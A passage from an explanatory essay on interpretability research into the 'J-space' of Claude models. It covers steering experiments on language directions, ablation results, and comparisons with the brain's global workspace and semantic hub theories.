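In another experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and "Bonjour" when asked for that language's word for "hello". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. A model can therefore represent the name of a language in a form that affects its answers to questions without using that representation to choose the language it writes in.

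The researchers also removed the ten most active directions at each position, over a range of layers. Even the most extensive removal barely affected sentiment classification, multiple-choice knowledge questions or finding answers in a text. Performance on translation, analogies and multi-step reasoning fell below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 when intact. The J-space therefore seems to matter more for using knowledge flexibly than for storing it, whereas patients with semantic dementia lose the knowledge itself, so it probably isn't the counterpart of the anterior temporal hub. The results don't amount to the lesion test either, because the researchers grouped them by task and not by data type.

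Dehaene and Naccache, two of the scientists who developed the brain theory, welcome the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) but list several differences. The brain's workspace depends on feedback loops that a transformer lacks, and probably on specialised cells with long connections. The brain's workspace also has a smaller capacity. They put human working memory at three or four items, while about 25 word directions can be active in the J-space at once. But many of these words are facets of the same idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all layers, and one or two in any single layer.

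In the brain, information enters the workspace abruptly, which neuroscientists call ignition. The Anthropic researchers tested for something similar by mixing the input vectors of two country names. In the early layers, the hidden states reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the model, they switched sharply to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache think this result supports ignition but doesn't fully demonstrate it.

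The workspace comparison also suggests a reason for anchoring. The researchers propose that the J-space consists of words because the model can only produce words, and they predict that the J-space of a model able to generate images could develop a visual part. If so, anchoring depends partly on what a model has to output, not just on which language dominates its training text. The prediction is hard to test with the current Jacobian lens, which looks only for directions linked to vocabulary tokens. In a model like Chameleon, whose vocabulary includes image codes, researchers could search for directions linked to those codes too.

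### What the analogy explains

Wu and colleagues find it unsurprising that brains and language models both have a semantic hub, because both have limited resources. Simulations by Jackson, Rogers and Lambon Ralph suggest that limited resources alone don't explain it. All seven of their networks had the same resources, but only some architectures developed good shared concepts. The outcome depended on whether a network had to use one hub for every mapping between senses. Studies of language models during training also give conflicting results on whether limited capacity causes them to share representations.

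The analogy at least partly explains why a model would represent images and sound in the same space as words, since connecting a picture with words is much the same problem for a model as for the brain. For languages, "hub" is mostly a name for the finding that translations have similar hidden states. The brain theory doesn't predict that finding or explain why English should lie closest to the shared space.
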